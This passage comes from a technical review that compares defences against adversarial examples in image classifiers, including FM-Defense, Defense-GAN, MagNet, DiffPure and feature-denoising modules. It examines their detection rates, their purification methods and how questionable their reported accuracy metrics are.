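The detector assumes that clean images keep their label when their features change. The MNIST results count against this, since 19% of clean digits have at least one code under which hardly any morph keeps the label. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers as FM-Defense, relies on the opposite assumption and fools classifiers by changing the latent codes of clean images. The attack has no pixel-level budget, so the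 image may change a good deal as long as it looks natural.

Their autoencoder also has 20 codes for digits and a penalty on dependence between the codes. An auxiliary classifier is trained to predict the digit from the codes while the encoder is trained to prevent this, which is meant to leave only features that all classes share. To attack an image, the program draws random changes to one code, decodes them and calculates the effective ratio, the share of changes that alter the label. It widens the search until this ratio and a measure of structural similarity to the original both exceed set minimums, then returns the smallest change that works. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier, but can query it and has its training data or similar data.

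The MNIST classifier had 99.1% accuracy on ordinary test images. An attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the sampled changes altered the label. By that measure, it succeeded on more than 80% of images with one fixed code, and on up to 100% when any code was allowed. The codes Wang and colleagues recommend to an attacker include number 13, which controls thickness. Code 13 also controls thickness in FM-Defense, which uses thickness as its standard example of a harmless feature.

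Both findings can hold, because the defender averages over all the changes while the attacker needs only one that works. For the same set of changes, the effective ratio is one minus the resistance. A clean 7 that loses its label on 20 of 100 thickness morphs has a resistance of 80%, so it passes a threshold of 30%, but an attacker could use any of those 20 morphs.

The two papers' results support each other at high thresholds. If nearly every digit has some code with an effective ratio of 10% or more, its resistance for that code is 90% or less, and a threshold just above 90% would flag almost all clean digits. FM-Defense flagged 87% of clean digits at a threshold of 85%.

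The two sets of results agree less well at low thresholds. The attack's success rate fell towards zero once more than half of the changes had to alter the label, which suggests that few clean digits have a resistance below 50%. Yet FM-Defense flagged 25% of clean digits at a threshold of 30%. The two methods use different autoencoders and classifiers. The attack also requires structural similarity, whereas a morph in FM-Defense only has to stay within the normal range of its code. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from changes large enough to alter the digit itself.

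The same doubt applies to the attack. Wang and colleagues measure similarity with automatic scores and describe a changed digit as one that could fool "both a classifier and human". If a person also sees a 1 where there used to be a 7, the classifier is right and the image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. For faces, structural similarity averaged only about 31 out of 100, or 32 with a component that sharpens the images, well below the default minimum of 52. The success rates are therefore an upper estimate of how often a harmless change of features fools the classifier.

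A change to one code that fools the classifier on one image of a digit also fools it on roughly 10 to 20% of other images of that digit, and the highest rate reported is about 30%. Most clean digits therefore keep their label under a given change, as FM-Defense assumes, but too many lose it for a detector that has to pass nearly every clean image.

Neither paper tests the FM-Defense detector on semantic adversarial examples. These have no pixel noise for the decoder to remove, so detection would depend on the feature changes alone. If the false label appears in only 20% of a code's normal range, morphs spread over the whole range would mostly return to the true label, and a threshold of 30% would catch the attack. But if the stochastic search finds its 100 morphs close to the starting point, they may all keep the false label, and the detector would miss the attack.

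### Rotations, shifts and image statistics

A defender can also test a label's stability without learning any features. *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation* (Tian, Yang and Cai, 2018) does this by shifting and rotating the image. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures statistical traces that an attack leaves in the image, without altering the image.

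| Detector | What it uses | Attacked images needed for training | Attackers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Defense (Wang and colleagues) | labels of up to 2,000 morphs | none | oblivious |
| Image transformation (Tian and colleagues) | classifier outputs for 45 copies | Carlini-Wagner | oblivious and adaptive |
| FeatureLens (Yang and colleagues) | 51 image statistics | one or more known attacks | oblivious, including one transfer attack |

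Tian and colleagues combine nine shifts of up to two pixels with five rotation angles, which gives 45 copies of each image. They feed the classifier's ten outputs for every copy, 450 numbers, to a small network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. When attackers did not know about the detector, it caught nearly 99% of Carlini-Wagner examples on digits and small photographs. Trained on that attack alone, it also caught 96.7% to 99.9% of FGSM and iterative FGSM examples on MNIST. When the attacker knew about the detector, the version with fixed angles caught almost no attacks, while random angles raised detection to around 70%.

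So high detection rates do not require semantic features, and 45 classifications take far less computation than 2,000. Wang and colleagues reasonably object that rotation and shifting affect different images inconsistently and that the detector has to learn from adversarial examples. However, they leave this detector out of their table of competing defences, so there is no direct comparison.

Tian and colleagues also provide evidence for the simpler explanation of FM-Defense's success, that the attacked images were only just inside the wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that controls how far it pushes the image past the boundary. Examples made with the lowest setting were the most sensitive to rotation. Detectors trained on low-confidence attacks also worked on high-confidence ones, except for the detector trained only on the lowest setting. Wang and colleagues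 give no confidence setting for their attack, and DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. FGSM fits this explanation less well because it always changes the image by the full amount allowed, but at a limit of 0.3 it adds so much noise that the decoder is unlikely to reproduce it.

Even a very small rotation can produce a more useful alarm than FM-Defense does on digits. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) reports a rotation-based detector that correctly identified 79.3% of adversarial images and 97% of clean ones in a test on 2,000 unseen images. It misses more attacks than FM-Defense does at a threshold of 30%. But in the stream of 10,000 images it would flag 297 clean ones, and about 21% of its alarms would be for real attacks, compared with under 4% for FM-Defense. The two tests used different data, so the comparison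 illustrates the value of a low false-alarm rate but is weaker evidence of which method is better.

FeatureLens, from December 2025, uses "features" in yet another sense, to mean 51 numbers that describe the image itself: nine summarise its frequencies, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe its edges and texture, and one measures its distance from a reference set of normal images. A small conventional classifier, with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. It does this without querying the classifier it protects.

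Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test attacks were the same, but fell as low as 86.17% when they differed. Every test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If the detector is equally likely to err on either kind, an accuracy of 99.75% means about 25 false alarms in the stream of 10,000, and 80% of flagged images would be attacks. At 86.17%, there would be about 1,370 false alarms, and only 6% of flagged images would be attacks.

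In that worst case, the detector still ranked a random attacked image above a random clean one about 99% of the time, but the cut-off learned from one attack did not suit another. A defender could set a new cut-off from clean images alone, as FM-Defense does, and might recover much of the lost accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear rule can separate clean images from attacked ones. However, the proof constructs the rule from one clean image and its own attacked version, and a linear rule can separate any two distinct points. It doesn't show that a single rule works for all images, so the evidence for FeatureLens comes from the experiments. These suggest that its accuracy depends on the strength of the perturbation. On images designed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests, accuracy rose from 86.82% when the perturbation was limited to 16/255 to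 98.20% when it was unlimited.

The 86.17% came from a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested on DAmageNet, a set of attacked ImageNet photographs. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, made all 50,000 images with a transfer attack that disrupts the parts of the picture a surrogate model relies on, so Yang and colleagues are mistaken in calling them "naturally adversarial examples". Each of the 13 networks that Chen, He and colleagues tested got more than 85% of the images wrong. FeatureLens, unlike FM-Defense, has therefore been tested against a transfer attack aimed at features, and its accuracy was lower on this attack than on any other unfamiliar attack in its tests.

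## Repairing an image by rebuilding it from its features

At the thresholds where FM-Defense detects nearly every attacked digit, it also flags most clean ones, so the defence is only usable if the purifier works. A purifier uses a generative model to redraw the image, and the classifier labels the new version. A model trained only on clean images should be unable to reproduce an adversarial perturbation. But it also cannot reproduce any other detail missing from its description of the image, so clean images lose detail too.

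### Which images FM-Defense repairs

Wang and colleagues do not repair every flagged image. They first measure how badly it failed the detector's tests. If $r_i$ is the image's resistance for code $i$ and $\theta_i$ is that code's threshold, the distance is

$$\mathrm{Dis}(r,\theta) = \sum_{i:\; r_i < \theta_i} |r_i - \theta_i|,$$

which counts only the codes that fell short. With a threshold of 30% for all 20 codes, a 7 that fails only the thickness test, at 22%, has a distance of 8 points. An image that loses its label on every morph of every code has a distance of 600. FM-Defense rejects an image whose distance exceeds a cut-off $\theta_d$ and repairs the rest.

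Wang and colleagues set the cut-off at the 90th percentile of the distances of clean validation images. They must mean only the flagged clean images, because the per-code thresholds flag at most 2% of the 2,000 validation images. If the whole set were used, the 90th percentile would be zero and FM-Defense would repair nothing. The cut-off is therefore based on at most 40 flagged images.

The rule assumes that images with a large distance are far from ordinary images and hard to repair, but on digits the opposite may often be true. If a false label disappears on every morph, the decoder has probably removed the perturbation, and the image is easy to repair. If the morphs share another label, the defender could use that one. An image just below the threshold keeps its false label on many morphs, which suggests that redrawing it will not help, yet FM-Defense tries to repair it.

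### Codes that carry the class

The codes that all classes share, such as thickness and slant, are not enough to repair an image well. Wang and colleagues found that an autoencoder with only these codes could restore digits with tiny perturbations but not those attacked with FGSM. They attribute this failure to the normal prior, which has a single peak and leaves little room for features that occur in only one class, such as the looped or flat foot of a 2. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Defending Adversaries Using Unsupervised Feature Clustering VAE*, similarly argue that the prior pulls the codes of different classes closer together, so their denoiser adds a variable that sorts the codes into clusters.

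FM-Defense gives the decoder two sets of codes, the shared codes $z_s$ and class-specific codes $z_u$. A separate network computes $z_u$. It learns from clean labelled images, and it assigns each class $c$ its own normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. For an image with true label $y$, training minimises the Gaussian-mixture loss

$$L_{GM} = -\log q_y - \lambda \log N_y, \qquad q_y = \frac{p_y N_y}{\sum_k p_k N_k},$$

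where $N_k$ is the density of class $k$'s normal distribution at $z_u$, $p_k$ is the frequency of class $k$, $q_y$ is the resulting probability of the true class, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first term is small when the codes fit the right class better than any other. The second is small when they lie close to that class's mean.

Suppose there is one code and two equally common classes, with means 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. For an image of the first class, a code of 1 adds about 0.02 to the loss through the first term and 0.14 through the second. A code of −10 adds almost nothing through the first term, because it fits the other class even worse, but about 5.1 through the second. The second term therefore keeps the codes in the region that the decoder will be trained on. Once this network is ready, the encoder for the shared codes and the decoder learn together to rebuild images from both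 sets of codes.

### When the guessed class is wrong

A suspicious image has no label, so the network outputs the class-specific features of "the most likely class". The purifier therefore contains a second classifier, and the repair begins with a guess at what the attacked image shows.

If the network mistakes an attacked 7 for a 3, the decoder receives the class-specific codes of a 3 together with the thickness and slant of the 7, and will probably draw a slanting 3. This removes the perturbation, but the protected classifier then labels the image a 3 because it now shows one. The shared codes may still hold some trace of the 7, but the decoder is unlikely to rely on it when the class-specific codes are so much clearer.

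How often the purifier redraws an image as the wrong class depends on how well attacks transfer between models. The attackers in Wang and colleagues' experiments computed their perturbations on the protected classifier. The guessing network has different weights, so the purifier recovers the right digit when the perturbation fails to transfer to that network. Simple attacks usually fail to transfer, but OPS images in the 2026 benchmark fooled even a vision transformer about nine times in ten. If a strong transfer attack fooled the guessing network as often, the purifier would redraw most attacked images as the wrong class.

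Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack on the purifier or report how often the guessing network is right about attacked images. If it is right as often as the complete purifier, the redrawing does not improve accuracy, and the defender could use the guess as the label.

### Three other purifiers

The three purifiers that Wang and colleagues compare with FM-Defense also learn only from clean images, but they find an image's description in different ways.

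*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) passes the image through an ordinary autoencoder, called a reformer, which should return a clean image almost unchanged and move an attacked one towards the clean data. MagNet also has a detector, which rejects images that the autoencoder reproduces badly. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it also rejects images when the classifier's output changes too much after reconstruction. FM-Defense's experiments do not check how reconstruction alone affects the classifier's output.

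MagNet's CIFAR-10 reformer has three small layers and never shrinks the image, so it mostly discards faint noise and some fine texture. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 90.6% to 86.8%, partly because its detectors rejected some of them. Strong perturbations pass through the reformer, and MagNet relies on the detectors to reject those. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, MagNet did worst when perturbations were too strong for the reformer to remove but not strong enough for the detectors to catch reliably. Carlini and Wagner soon defeated the whole system in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

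Defense-GAN replaces the encoder with a search. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a generator $G$ that turns random codes into realistic images. Given a suspicious image $x$, they look for the codes whose image comes closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and give $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points, or 2,000 steps per image. More steps bring clean images closer to the original, but with an attacked image the accuracy eventually falls, because the search begins to reproduce parts of the perturbation. The number of steps therefore has to suit an attack that the defender has not seen.

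Defense-GAN discards any detail its generator cannot reproduce. This does little harm on digits, but clothes have more detail. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy against FGSM attacks computed on a substitute model fell from 88.4% at a perturbation size of 0.1 to 51.3% at 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues note that people also struggle to recognise clothes at the larger size.

The featurized bidirectional GAN (FBGAN) of Bao and colleagues describes a digit with one category and a few continuous codes. Its encoder infers these codes in one pass, without a search, and its generator redraws the image from them. During training, a discriminator compares pairs of images and codes so that the encoder and generator learn to invert each other. A further term in the training objective rewards the generator when another network can recover the codes from its images, so every code must visibly affect the image.

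This description is so short that two shirts with the same category and similar values for the other codes look alike once redrawn. A detail the classifier relied on to tell a shirt from a coat, such as a collar or a row of buttons, may be lost. With FBGAN, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.3% to 97.6% on MNIST, from 91.2% to 82.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 93.7% to 83.4% on house numbers. Bao and colleagues also ran Defense-GAN on the first two datasets and measured 93.6% and 78.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, redrawing clean images with FBGAN lowered accuracy by nine points, while a moderate PGD attack, with a budget of 0.1, lowered it by only about five more, to 76.9%. The encoder also has to pick a category before the generator can draw the image, so a wrong pick has the same consequence as in FM-Defense.

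### The reported comparison

Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent, for attackers who did not know about the defence.

| Attack | Images | No defence | FM-Defense | Defense-GAN | MagNet | FBGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 21.2 | 99.8 | 83.21 | 74.6 | 80.43 |
| FGSM | CelebA | 7.6 | 99.9 | 32.17 | 59.2 | 33.71 |
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST | 0 | 98.78 | 80.11 | 19.6 | 90.8 |
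| Carlini-Wagner | CelebA | 0 | 98.9 | 28.22 | 40.5 | 35.5 |
| DeepFool | MNIST | 9.1 | 99.7 | 81.14 | 49.4 | not reported |
| DeepFool | CelebA | 2.1 | 99.8 | 30.17 | 53.4 | not reported |

FM-Defense scores highest in every test, by about 40 points or more on faces. But its scores are too high to be ordinary classification accuracy. With the defence on, accuracy is 98.3% on clean digits but 99.8% on digits attacked with FGSM. The mismatch is larger on faces, where the undefended classifier identifies 94.7% of clean images and the defended one supposedly identifies 98.9% to 99.9% of attacked images. If these were ordinary accuracies, repair would have to make a face easier to identify than it was in the original photograph.

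The likeliest explanation is that a rejected attack counts as a success. Meng and Chen adopt this rule openly: MagNet decides correctly on an attacked image if it either rejects it or gives it the right label. That is how MagNet can score 100% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.05 when it gets only 86.8% of clean ones right. Wang and colleagues do not define a correct decision, but they give a formula for "final accuracy":

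$$\text{TruePositive} + \text{TrueNegative} + \frac{\text{Recovered}}{\text{Salvageable}}.$$

True positives are the attacks that the detector flags, true negatives are the clean images that it passes, and the last term is the share of images sent for repair that regain their correct label. Taken literally, the formula isn't an accuracy, because the face detector makes no mistakes and the first two terms therefore add up to 100% of the test images before the repairs are counted. Some weighting must be missing, but the formula appears to count detection itself as a success.

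The results on faces also suggest that Wang and colleagues did not count rejected images as errors. Final accuracy fell as they repaired a larger share of the flagged faces, and they could reach 100% by choosing a suitable share. If a rejected face counted as an error, repairing fewer faces could not produce a perfect score. Wang and colleagues may also have tested only images that the classifier got right before the attack, which would remove part of the mismatch, but they describe the selection as random.

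A defence's score can change greatly depending on whether rejected images count as successes. Out of 1,000 attacked images, for example, a detector might miss 10, reject 600 and send 390 for repair, of which 350 regain the right label. The defence scores 95% if rejections count as successes, but 35% if only correct labels count. Among the 400 images that received any label, 87.5% are right. If rejections count, a defence that rejected every image would score 100% on attacks. Rejection is reasonable at a passport gate, where an officer can look at the traveller, but of little use to a car that has to read a road sign. Wang and colleagues do not state how many attacks their defence rejected, so readers cannot convert its 99.8% score into a share of correct labels.

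Their figures for the repairs alone are less clear than the headline result suggests. For Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, they write that the share of repaired images with the right label declines slightly as they repair more images, but stays above 95%. They also report that the share is nearly 90% for attacked images when they repair the fewest. These figures cannot both be true of attacked images, but either would be a good result against an attacker who ignored the guessing network.

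The competing defences may also have been at a disadvantage. Meng and Chen report 99.5% for MagNet against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 99.4% against DeepFool, while Wang and colleagues report 19.6% and 49.4%. The strength of the attack does not easily explain the gap, since MagNet stayed above 99% on MNIST at every confidence level Meng and Chen tried. Wang and colleagues may have run only MagNet's reformer, in which case rejected inputs counted as successes for FM-Defense but not for MagNet. Samangouei and colleagues, who describe MagNet as a reformer only, measured 2% to 4% for it under the Carlini-Wagner attack, though their attacker knew the defence. The discrepancy is smaller for Defense-GAN. Samangouei and colleagues, who created it, measured 88% to 94% on MNIST against FGSM from a substitute model, Wang and colleagues 83%, and Bao and colleagues 82%. A fair comparison would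 give every purifier the same detector, or none, and count correct labels.

### Features that do not reveal the attack

A purifier can also learn what to remove by training on attacked images. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* trains an encoder and a discriminator against each other. The encoder turns attacked images into features, and the discriminator predicts from those features which attack produced each image. The encoder learns to produce features for which the discriminator rates all attacks equally likely. A second penalty pushes the features of every attack towards the same normal distribution, which should help with attacks that were absent from training. A decoder then rebuilds the clean image from the features. Decoders trained on squared error tend to produce blurry images, so another discriminator penalises images that look artificial.

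The result, ARN, discards only what distinguishes one attack from another or hinders the reconstruction, so the classifier still receives most of the image's detail. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, ARN raised the classifier's error rate only from 7.67% to 8.21%. Although ARN was trained on two versions of PGD, the error rate was 38.66% against untargeted PGD, compared with 11.47% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which it had not seen.

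The experiments also show that the choice of training attacks matters. After training on PGD alone, 13.73% of targeted spatial attacks, which move parts of the image instead of adding noise, succeeded against ARN on MNIST. When untargeted spatial attacks replaced one of the PGD versions in training, the rate fell to 7.94%. But training on attacked images loses the main convenience of FM-Defense, which needs none. Another weakness is that if every training attack leaves the same trace, the trace does not help the discriminator identify the attack, so only the reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder to remove it.

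### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, do without a short description of the image. Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. It has become the standard diffusion-based defence for images, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026). DiffPure first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $\eta$,

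$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta,$$

and then runs the diffusion model backwards from $x(t^*)$ to a clean image. The time $t^*$ runs from 0, which means no noise, to 1, which means almost nothing else, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 along the way. *LightPure* (2024) puts the useful range at 7.5% to 15% of the full process.

With the usual noise schedule, stopping 15% of the way through the noising process multiplies each pixel value by about 0.89 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 4/255 shrinks to 0.028, about a seventeenth of the noise. Large shapes remain visible because the noise averages out over their many pixels, but fine texture is lost, and the diffusion model replaces it with something plausible. A classifier that distinguishes two dog breeds by their coats may then be relying on texture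 that the diffusion model generated.

Nie and colleagues prove two results about the choice of $t^*$. As the noise increases, the distribution of attacked images never moves further from the distribution of clean ones, measured by KL divergence. This supports adding more noise, though it concerns whole distributions and does not guarantee the right label for any single image. Second, with high probability the purified image $\hat{x}$ satisfies

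$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*),$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where DiffPure does nothing and the perturbation remains. It is therefore a reason to keep the noise low, and no proof that purification brings an image closer to the original. The defender has to find the best setting by experiment.

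Adding too much noise can change an image's class. *NADD* (2026) calls this purification error, in which the diffusion model returns a convincing image of a different class with no visible noise left, as also happens after a wrong guess in FM-Defense. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off in how much noise to add, and its stronger attacks lowered the scores of diffusion-based defences.

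Even a successful purifier may not restore the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in different parts of an image. They seldom reversed a perturbation, and more often smoothed it or redirected it into a consistent pattern. Diffusion purifiers also altered the structure of clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression left it mostly intact.

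### Keeping the meaning while removing the noise

Several purifiers from 2025 and 2026 try to protect the content that noise and redrawing can destroy. *DBLP* (2025) encodes the attacked image into latent codes, adds noise to them, and guides the reconstruction with maps of the image's edges at several scales. The edges should keep an object's outline in place while the model replaces its texture. But when deployed, a purifier must take both the codes and the edges from the attacked image, so a strong perturbation could affect both.

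In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a model that has learned to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that adversarial noise severely distorts the relationships between patches, so their purifier adjusts the image until those relationships are consistent again. The relationships are semantic in the sense that an ear patch belongs with the other patches of the same dog, which is closer to the content of a photograph than FM-Defense's randomly chosen feature map. They then fine-tune the model with a classification loss, so unlike DiffPure it learns from class labels.

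*PurSAMERE* (2026) searches for a nearby image, as Defense-GAN does, but it is not limited to images that a generator can produce from a few codes. It looks for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct well after random noise is added, favouring images whose neighbours are also easy to reconstruct. The purifier is deterministic, so its errors are easier for both the defender and the attacker to reproduce.

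*CLIPure* (2025) adjusts an image's feature vector without rebuilding the image, so it needs no decoder to fill in details such as fur or buttons. It protects CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space and labels an image with the caption whose vector points in the most similar direction. CLIPure moves the image's vector towards values that are more likely for clean images, ignoring its length, which doesn't affect the label. However, the perturbation has already passed through CLIP's image encoder by then, and may have moved a dog's vector among those typical of cats. Such a vector is already likely for a clean image, so making it more likely may not restore the correct label.

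## Denoising and reweighting the classifier's own features

A purified image can look right to a person and still disturb the classifier's activations, so some defences work on the activations directly. The defender can train an image cleaner to restore the activations, build a filter into the network, or use the activations at test time to correct the input.

Many of these defences use an adversarially trained classifier, which makes it hard to tell how much the defence itself contributes. In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18, a small standard network, using PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the network classified no CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy to 42%, and other groups reach 48% to 49% with the same network. A defence that scores 52% on top of adversarial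 training has therefore added only a few points, and even those may depend on the attack used to measure them.

### Training an image cleaner on feature differences

Errors of the same size add equally to a denoiser's pixel loss, but they can affect the classifier very differently. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, an error that lines up with the classifier's weights shifts its output far more than a random error of the same size. What remains of an attack after denoising might line up in this way.

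In a deep network the error can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer enlarged it by 30% relative to the rest of the signal, it would be almost 14 times as large after ten layers. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call this the error amplification effect. Their denoiser, HGD, cleans the image before classification, but its training loss compares activations deep inside the classifier:

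$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoiser's output for the attacked version, and $f_l$ is the output of the classifier's layer $l$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes three variants, all of which train only the denoiser. The first compares activations at the topmost convolutional layer, and the second compares the logits, the class scores that the classifier turns into probabilities. The third replaces the comparison with the classifier's ordinary loss and, unlike the other two, needs labels.

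HGD needs attacked images for training but doesn't require an adversarially trained classifier. It won the defence competition at the NIPS conference by a large margin. Liao and colleagues also reported better robustness against attackers with full access to the classifier, but later attacks with such access broke the defence.

A denoiser trained on a few known attacks may fail on others. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore generate new perturbations throughout training. Their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) learns with the help of a fixed network $F$, a VGG classifier trained on ImageNet. Each round of training has four steps:

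1. Add random noise to a clean image $x$. Without the noise, the image's features would match the clean ones exactly, and the gradient would give the attack no direction.
2. Change the pixels repeatedly to push the features further from those of $x$, while staying within the perturbation budget. The result is $x'$.
3. Run the purifier $P$ on $x'$ and update it to bring the features back.
4. Update a critic, a network that learns to tell purified images from clean ones.

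The attack in step 2 maximises the feature distortion $\Delta(x,x') = d(F_n(x), F_n(x'))$, where $F_n$ is the output of layer $n$ and $d$ measures distance. In step 3 the purifier minimises

$$\Delta(x, P(x')) + 0.01\,\|P(x')-x\|_2 + 0.005\,L_{adv},$$

where $L_{adv}$ is low when the critic rates the purified image as at least as natural as the clean one. The purifier has no direct connection from input to output, because such a shortcut could carry the perturbation past it.

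Training NRP requires no class labels. Naseer and colleagues trained it on 25,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a general image collection, and then used it without retraining to protect ImageNet classifiers and object detectors. Without the feature loss, training didn't converge to a useful purifier, while removing the pixel loss made little difference. A version trained to remove Gaussian noise failed against translation-invariant attacks, which average the gradient over shifted copies of an image.

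For their main result, Naseer and colleagues computed such an attack on an ensemble of surrogate models with a budget of 16/255. When NRP processed the images first, the attack fooled an adversarially trained classifier on 31.9% of them. With seven other input-processing defences, it succeeded on 74.5% to 84.9%. The lowest of those seven rates was for a purifier called APE-GAN, but the paper gives the previous best as 82.6% in the abstract, which is the figure for HGD, and as 79.8% in the main text.

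Their results for a single surrogate, ResNet-152, separate the effect of the purifier, NRP, from that of adversarial training. The attack fooled an ordinary Inception-ResNet 74.2% of the time and an adversarially trained one 47.7% of the time, a difference of about 26 points. Putting NRP in front of the trained network lowered the rate by about 30 more points, to 17.8%. With HGD there instead, the rate was 51.8%, so if the settings match, HGD did not make the network more resistant. NRP lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. These results date from 2020, before attacks such as STM and OPS, and the attacker did not account for the purifier.

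### Filtering, suppressing and restoring activations

Image cleaners leave the classifier unchanged, but other defences add a small module between two of the classifier's layers and train the whole network together, almost always with adversarial training.

In 2019, Xie and colleagues proposed the feature denoising block, one of the first defences of this kind. It applies a non-local filter, which replaces the activation at each position with an average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the feature maps at each position. The averaging would largely remove scattered activity that a perturbation has caused in, for example, an empty sky, but it can also blur small details that the classifier needs.

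Channel suppression relies on the observation that the features most vulnerable to attack are often concentrated in certain channels, the individual feature maps that a layer outputs. Two modules from 2021, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) and Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), identify these channels for each image and reduce their activations. CAS trains a small auxiliary classifier on the channels and uses its weights for a class to measure each channel's importance. During training it uses the weights for the true class, but at test time it uses those for the class the auxiliary classifier predicts. A wrong prediction strengthens the channels typical of the wrong class, much as a wrong prediction in FM-Defense makes the purifier draw the wrong digit. CIFS reduces this risk by considering several likely classes.

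Turning down a channel discards whatever useful information it still carries. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), which Kim, Cho and colleagues published in 2023, tries to restore that information. It works on individual activations rather than whole channels:

1. A small network gives each activation in the feature map $z$ a value close to 0 or 1. These values form a mask $m$, in which 1 means robust.
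2. The module uses the mask to split the map into a robust part, $m \odot z$, and a non-robust part, $(1-m) \odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies position by position.
3. A second network $R$ computes a correction from the non-robust part.
4. The module adds the robust part and the corrected non-robust part:

$$\tilde{z} = m \odot z + (1-m) \odot \big(z + R((1-m)\odot z)\big).$$

Auxiliary losses train the networks to split the features into a robust part and a non-robust part. A classifier must predict the true label from the robust part and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust part. After the non-robust part is corrected, the classifier must predict the true label from it too.

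The following invented example has a feature map with four activations. The next layer computes a score by multiplying them by the weights 1, 1, 0.5 and −2, adding the results and subtracting 2.5. A positive score means "bird", the correct answer. The mask marks the two activations on the right as non-robust.

| Feature map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
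| Clean image | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Attacked image | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −3.1 |
| Non-robust activations deleted | 1.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Non-robust activations corrected | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Deleting the two activations removes most of the damage, but also removes the evidence for a bird at the top right, so the label is still wrong. FSR restores the correct label by adding 0.8 to one activation and subtracting 1.3 from the other. It has to estimate both corrections from the attacked activations alone, which it can do only if the attack leaves a pattern similar to those in training.

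*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) splits the activations by spatial frequency instead of using a learned mask. Earlier studies had found that perturbations mainly target high-frequency features, such as fine texture. The method adjusts these features with a three-layer convolutional network, rather than deleting them as a low-pass filter would, and adds them back to the unchanged low-frequency features. It also aims to correct the excessive reliance on low frequencies that adversarial training can cause.

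Two later papers compare these modules on the same task: *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each module adds to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. AutoAttack combines three attacks that use gradients with one that only queries the classifier, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier resists all four.

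| Module | Reported by | Clean images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature denoising | Lao and colleagues | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| CAS | Gonçalves and colleagues | −2.6 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| CAS | Lao and colleagues | +0.8 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| CIFS | Gonçalves and colleagues | −4.4 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| CIFS | Lao and colleagues | −5.2 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| FSR | Gonçalves and colleagues | −2.3 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
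| FSR | Lao and colleagues | −3.6 | +4.3 | +2.3 |

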